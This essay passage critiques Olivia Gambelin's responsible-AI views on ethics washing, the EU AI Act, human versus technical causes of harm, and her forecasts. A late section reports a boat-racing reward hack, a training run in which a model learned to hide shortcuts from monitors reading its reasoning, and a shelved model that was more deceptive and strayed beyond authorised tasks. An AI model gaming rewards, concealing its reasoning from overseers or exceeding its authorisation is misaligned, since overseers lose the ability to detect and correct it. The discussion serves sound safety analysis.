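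These figures fit better with what she had told William Blair nine months earlier, that engagement dropped whenever Instagram tested hiding likes. On that account, visible likes lasted because they kept engagement up. The public did eventually react against social media, but much of that reaction came through law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Australia has barred under-16s from social media, that the UK recently followed, and that more than ten other jurisdictions are considering similar restrictions. The reaction took about two decades, and an executive planning five years ahead would have done very well by ignoring the risk.

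Her other Facebook example, that suicide rates doubled or tripled after the Like button came out, is wrong. The official American rate was 11.8 per 100,000 people in 2009, when the button appeared, and 12.1 in 2010. She may have been thinking of girls aged 10 to 14, whose suicide rate did triple, but from 0.5 to 1.5 per 100,000 and over the 15 years to 2014.

There is better evidence that Facebook harmed people in other ways. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. This is good evidence that Facebook caused the decline, but it concerns a period before the Like button existed and doesn't show a rise in suicides. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the wider research in 2023 and concluded that it did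 not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. No study appears to have isolated the button's effect on suicide. Gambelin doesn't need the claim about suicide, because a company has enough reason to study a feature's effects early if it might be making students depressed.

### Proclamations and ethics washing

Gambelin mostly criticizes companies that mean well but stop too early, whereas people usually accuse a company of ethics washing when they think it is insincere. Some of these companies issue a proclamation that doesn't help anyone make decisions. In others, teams profess the same values but give her different answers about how one of them works in practice. A customer who read such a company's website would get the wrong idea, even though nobody at the company was lying.

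Ali and colleagues call this gap "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations, and distinguish two forms. In one, the official policy has little to do with people's daily work; in the other, people follow the policy faithfully but it doesn't produce the intended result. Gambelin's question is good for finding the first problem but would miss the second, since five teams could all describe the same fairness check and never change a product because of it. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. A harder question for each team would be which decision the value last changed, and what the team gave up to make that change.

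Individuals as well as companies can profess values and ignore them. Harcourt (2026) argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that people who criticise AI can overlook their own part in the values and behaviour it reflects. Someone who denounces addictive apps but spends three hours a day on them helps make them profitable.

### Law as the minimum

Gambelin told William Blair that ethics deals with grey areas, and that once people work out a definite answer, it moves into regulation. She sees law as the minimum a company must do, and ethics as what it should do beyond that. She also thinks legislators are slow and often lack experience of building the technology. The first draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, did not mention generative AI, and its drafters had to revise it after ChatGPT was released.

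Gambelin told AI Data Analytics Network that companies make a mistake when they put off responsible AI and wait for the AI Act to specify what they must do. She advises clients on when and how to follow regulations but leaves the compliance work to others.

Companies that waited for the EU's AI Act are still waiting for all of it to apply. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) covers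 the enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | Apply since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025; the EU's AI Office can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since August 2026 |
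| Duties for most standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Start in August 2028 |

These duties don't fit her picture of law as a set of settled answers. A company that develops a high-risk system will have to judge which remaining risks are acceptable, look for biases in its data that could harm people, and design human oversight to suit the danger. Some duties that already apply also require judgement. The Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and a bank can't use a checklist to determine when a nudge about loans becomes one of these techniques. To comply, a company needs people who can reason about values and a process that gives them time to do it. That is a good argument for hiring someone like Gambelin,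 but it means that ethics is part of complying with the law, not just of going beyond it.

The delay also shows that law depends on politics as well as on what people have worked out. The duties for high-risk systems didn't change when the EU postponed them by 16 months. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, criticizes the EU in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for making cosmetic changes and giving itself more time. Until December 2027 an employer can use AI to screen applicants without meeting those duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. Gambelin's advice to go beyond the legal minimum is unusually practical here, because the employer can read the future requirements now and start meeting them early.

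Starting early costs money. The European Commission estimates the added cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. That would be a minor expense for a bank but might matter to a start-up. A company that buys a system still takes on the developer's obligations if it puts its own brand on the system or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

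Law also supplies much of the business case. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often win support by pointing to regulation, including future regulation. Fines under the AI Act reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and those figures are easier to show a board than the value of trust. Postponing the high-risk duties presumably weakened that argument for a while.

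### Who the business case leaves out

Gambelin leaves bad actors to regulators and non-profits, but she told William Blair that she also can't reach entrepreneurs who focus on short-term benefits and move fast without any accountability. This second group is much larger, and most of its members intend no harm. It would include many of the product managers whom Ali and colleagues' interviewees were trying to persuade. The business case therefore works best on companies already willing to listen.

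Companies that work to make their AI responsible also need regulators. If one lender spends six months removing bias from its model and a competitor launches without checking, the careful lender may lose customers before anyone notices the difference. A law that binds both lenders removes most of that disadvantage. Gambelin sometimes treats enforcement as somebody else's job, although her own clients depend on it to avoid losing business to less careful competitors.

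For some products, there is no business case for ethics. A company that sells software for making sexual deepfakes without consent, or AI-generated child abuse material, can have loyal and satisfied customers because the people it harms are not its customers. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Digital Omnibus widened the AI Act's restrictions on both kinds of material.

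## Whether AI's problems lie in people or in the systems

In March 2025, Gambelin told Pondering AI that "9 times out of 10" AI's challenges are human ones, which come from the staff and processes behind a product. In her view, the technology is only the small, visible part of the problem. She said a team's choice of model design or dataset very rarely decides whether the product does ethical damage. She allowed for exceptions, because in philosophy there is always an outlier. AI safety researchers worry most about these exceptions, where a system behaves in ways that nobody chose.

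### Why she looks at people first

Hugo Scott-Gall, who interviewed Gambelin for William Blair, asked whether the police could arrest the wrong person because of facial recognition and then say the AI did it. She said they couldn't. Nobody can prosecute an AI system, so the blame has to fall on a person or a company.

The case of Robert Williams supports her. Detroit police arrested him in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a security image and detectives relied on the match. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. That rule would probably have kept Williams out of jail without any change to the algorithm.

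Gambelin also thinks companies are running out of excuses. A firm could once say it didn't know that the labels people attach to training data can introduce bias. People in her field now consider this common knowledge, so she would tell the firm it should have known better.

Her "9 times out of 10" is an impression from consulting and probably reflects who her clients are. Companies that buy AI mostly have trouble with staff training, incentives and workflows, while a laboratory that trains large models would have a different mix of problems. The claim is also hard to disprove, because people build every part of an AI system and any fault can be traced to someone. It is most useful when it helps identify what to fix, as in the Williams case.

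### Curious users rather than curious machines

Gambelin's current research is about making users curious, rather than building machines that seem curious. She told Pondering AI that technology can reflect a value only as far as its designers understand it, and that curiosity is complicated. It can be "horizontal", moving across many subjects, or "vertical", going deep into one. It depends on a person's confidence and appetite for risk.

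She thinks designers could help users develop other values in the same way. Some founders and companies are working with her on experiments, and she will use the research in her next book. She gives no example of a product that develops curiosity, but a research assistant might show users where experts disagree and let them follow the argument, instead of giving them a finished summary.

The best evidence for the idea comes from education. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising maths. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer, and some used neither. Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. In a later exam without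 AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the group with neither, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

Two products built on the same model therefore had different effects on their users, as Gambelin would expect. But the tutor only avoided the harm and didn't make students better at maths. Curiosity is also harder to measure than exam scores, so she will need a way to tell whether her designs work.

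Gambelin also wants people to strengthen the abilities AI can't copy, such as emotional intelligence and reading body language, which she calls human "superpowers". This is a weaker argument, because the list may shrink as AI improves. Her curiosity proposal doesn't depend on this argument, since people can have good reasons to stay curious even if a machine can do the research for them.

### What she has said about existential risk

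Gambelin has said little publicly about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Her clearest statement came in March 2024, when Scott-Gall asked whether AI that makes big decisions outside human control would require global coordination. She told William Blair that there was "absolutely a strong need" for it, because AI systems can reach a global scale. She added that particular uses must still respect cultural differences, and that this makes cooperation harder. China and the United States, for example, approach AI very differently.

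This is a sensible division. Governments could agree to test whether models help people make biological weapons while disagreeing about how a chatbot should discuss religion. But a government can also describe surveillance or censorship as a cultural matter, and Gambelin didn't say who would decide what counts as one.

She also didn't say how likely a catastrophe is or how it might happen. Elsewhere, an AI takeover comes up mainly as something people fear. In October 2024 her newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, ran an essay called "A Curious Case of AI", subtitled "An alternative option to the fear of an AI overlord takeover". Two months later she joked to Byford about clients who are relieved to find they can use AI "without the AI overlords taking over and me losing my job". AIhub's *2022 in review with Olivia Gambelin* (2023) lists the limits of artificial general intelligence, consciousness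 and robot rights among the subjects she had discussed with him earlier, but the list doesn't show her position on any of them.

She does think some AI products are unacceptable. In his description of their October 2025 interview, Jacob Ward mentions her worries about the "top truly unacceptable category of AI product", but he doesn't name the category.

Gambelin treats safety and ethics as parts of responsible AI, but others have argued bitterly over which deserves more attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered over 30,000 signatures. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers and neglected harm that AI companies were already doing. *Don't slip into binary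 thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as an emerging conflict of identity between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones.

Some groups take a middle position. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but doesn't focus only on hypothetical superintelligence, because today's most capable models already need urgent governance. Gambelin's scheme can accommodate both concerns but gives no guidance on how to divide money or attention between them. This omission matters a great deal to a company that trains the most powerful models, though hardly at all to a bank adopting a chatbot.

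### How a well-meaning company can train a misbehaving system

Developers train a large model by rewarding certain results rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gets more of those results. The developers can read the numbers but can't easily tell what the model has learned. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) points to signs of situational awareness, a model's apparent grasp of its own circumstances. He thinks they are a symptom of something "fiendishly complex" inside the system that people can't fully explain or predict. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which trains such models.

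In 2016 he and Dario Amodei described a much simpler example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This happened because the researchers, who had no bad intentions, chose a reward that differed slightly from their goal.

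The argument for existential risk extends this to far more capable systems. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) sets out a version of the argument in order to criticise it. In this version, training may produce a system that pursues goals even if its developers never meant to create one. If such a system were more capable than any human and had the wrong goals, people might not be able to correct it. The boat going in circles doesn't show that this will happen, but it does show how developers with good intentions can still build a system that pursues the wrong goal.

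Google reported a more worrying example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. In one training run, Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning. This made the misbehaviour harder to see. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

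Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

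Gambelin doesn't appear to have commented on either case, so this reply is a reconstruction. She could say that people were responsible both times. Google's staff let the penalty apply to the model's reasoning, and they had reason to know the danger. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had already shown, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide them. A better check on the training set-up might have caught the error. At OpenAI, people had written a release standard, and someone had the authority to enforce it even if that meant giving up a launch. Gambelin asks companies for this kind of checkpoint.

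The reply is right about responsibility, and a good process clearly helped OpenAI. But OpenAI couldn't learn from that process how to train a model that would pass. Its staff presumably wanted GPT-6.1 to be honest, and they wouldn't have learned from a workshop on honesty which part of the training to change. Researchers also had to run an experiment to learn the lesson about penalties. Before then, a conscientious team might have penalised bad reasoning on purpose. Gambelin can fairly say "you should have known better" only after alignment researchers have discovered the relevant facts.

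Her ratio may be about right for a company that pays to use a chatbot, but the tenth problem could be worse than the other nine combined for a developer of the most capable models.

### Writing values for the model itself

Gambelin wants values to guide people rather than machines, but developers now try to use them to guide both. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company retired much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

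This looks a lot like one of Gambelin's living definitions, except that the developer also uses it to shape a model. OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation, within firm boundaries that the company sets, so the document gives more guidance than her method on which value comes first. It also makes her distinction harder to keep, because OpenAI's staff are using their values to direct a technology by trying to give the model values.

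Whether the training works is a separate question. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude raises the question of why anyone should believe that the moral reasons Claude gives for its actions really explain them. Google's training run makes this a practical worry, since a model's written reasoning can improve while its conduct doesn't. Gambelin's usual test, asking people how a value works in practice, would not be enough here, because developers also have to compare a model's answers with what it does.

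### From building AI to using it

Before generative AI, Gambelin worked mostly on the design of AI systems and assumed that every company already used AI. She told Byford that the rush to adopt chatbots showed her that almost none had. While helping clients adopt them, she found that people often used AI in ways its designers hadn't expected. She concluded that how people use a system tends to matter far more than the technology, and that good design achieves nothing if the developer ignores that use. Watson-Howland's podcast notes, *AI Ethics & Life of an AI CEO*, summarize her view similarly.

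Byford was less comfortable with the change. He felt that a couple of big companies had sidestepped responsible AI by releasing their products and leaving everyone else to accept them. Gambelin thinks that as more companies adopt responsible practices, they will demand better technology from their suppliers, and attention will return to how developers build it.

Large customers can demand better privacy terms or clearer documentation, but they are less likely to ask for improvements they can't see. A customer would have had little chance of discovering the hidden shortcuts in Google's training run, which Google found in its own data. Pressure to fix problems like that has to come from the developer's own researchers or from outside testers with enough access.

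### Her forecasts two years later

At the end of the conversation, recorded on 2 December 2024, Byford asked for predictions for the next two years. He suggested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and Gambelin agreed, reasoning that they are easy to talk to, like Siri and Alexa. Their prediction was right. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour. Gambelin didn't mention how long agents would be able to work alone. That has turned out to matter more, and longer independent work leaves users fewer chances to apply their own values during a task.

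She also expected companies to move from giant general models to ones they would build on their own data for specific purposes. She thought these would be more accurate and private and use less energy. She was right that a few providers would dominate the large models, but the shift away from them doesn't seem to have happened. Many companies instead connect a general model to their own records. This can make its answers more accurate, but the company still depends on a large model and uses the energy needed to run it.

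Gambelin's forecast of "vastly different job titles" within two years was too strong. She had started to say five years but shortened it to match the podcast's schedule. An October 2026 article on AIhub does describe growing employment in "cleaning up" after language models and checking their quality, but it also asks how rewarding these jobs are. Gambelin had expected the new job market to be exciting for people willing to adapt.

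Her last prediction was that some people, especially the young, would want less technology, and that this might become a subculture. Such a subculture may well exist, but most young people haven't joined it. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 44% of American teenagers said they had cut back on social media. But *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, published by 404 Media in November 2026, reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

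Gambelin also told Byford that she couldn't build a website in Python with ChatGPT because she didn't know how to code, and that she would need months just to learn what to ask. She was probably too pessimistic, since a simple website doesn't need Python and chatbots could already write one. Within a year, building software by describing it to an AI had become so common that Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year for 2025.

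Her underlying point, that people need to know a field to ask good questions about it, has lasted better. In 2025 an employee of the coding company Replit examined 1,645 web apps that people had made with Lovable, a competing tool that builds software from plain descriptions. He found that 170 of them let anyone see their users' information, such as names and email addresses. Their makers had built working apps without knowing how to code, but many probably didn't know to ask who could read the database.
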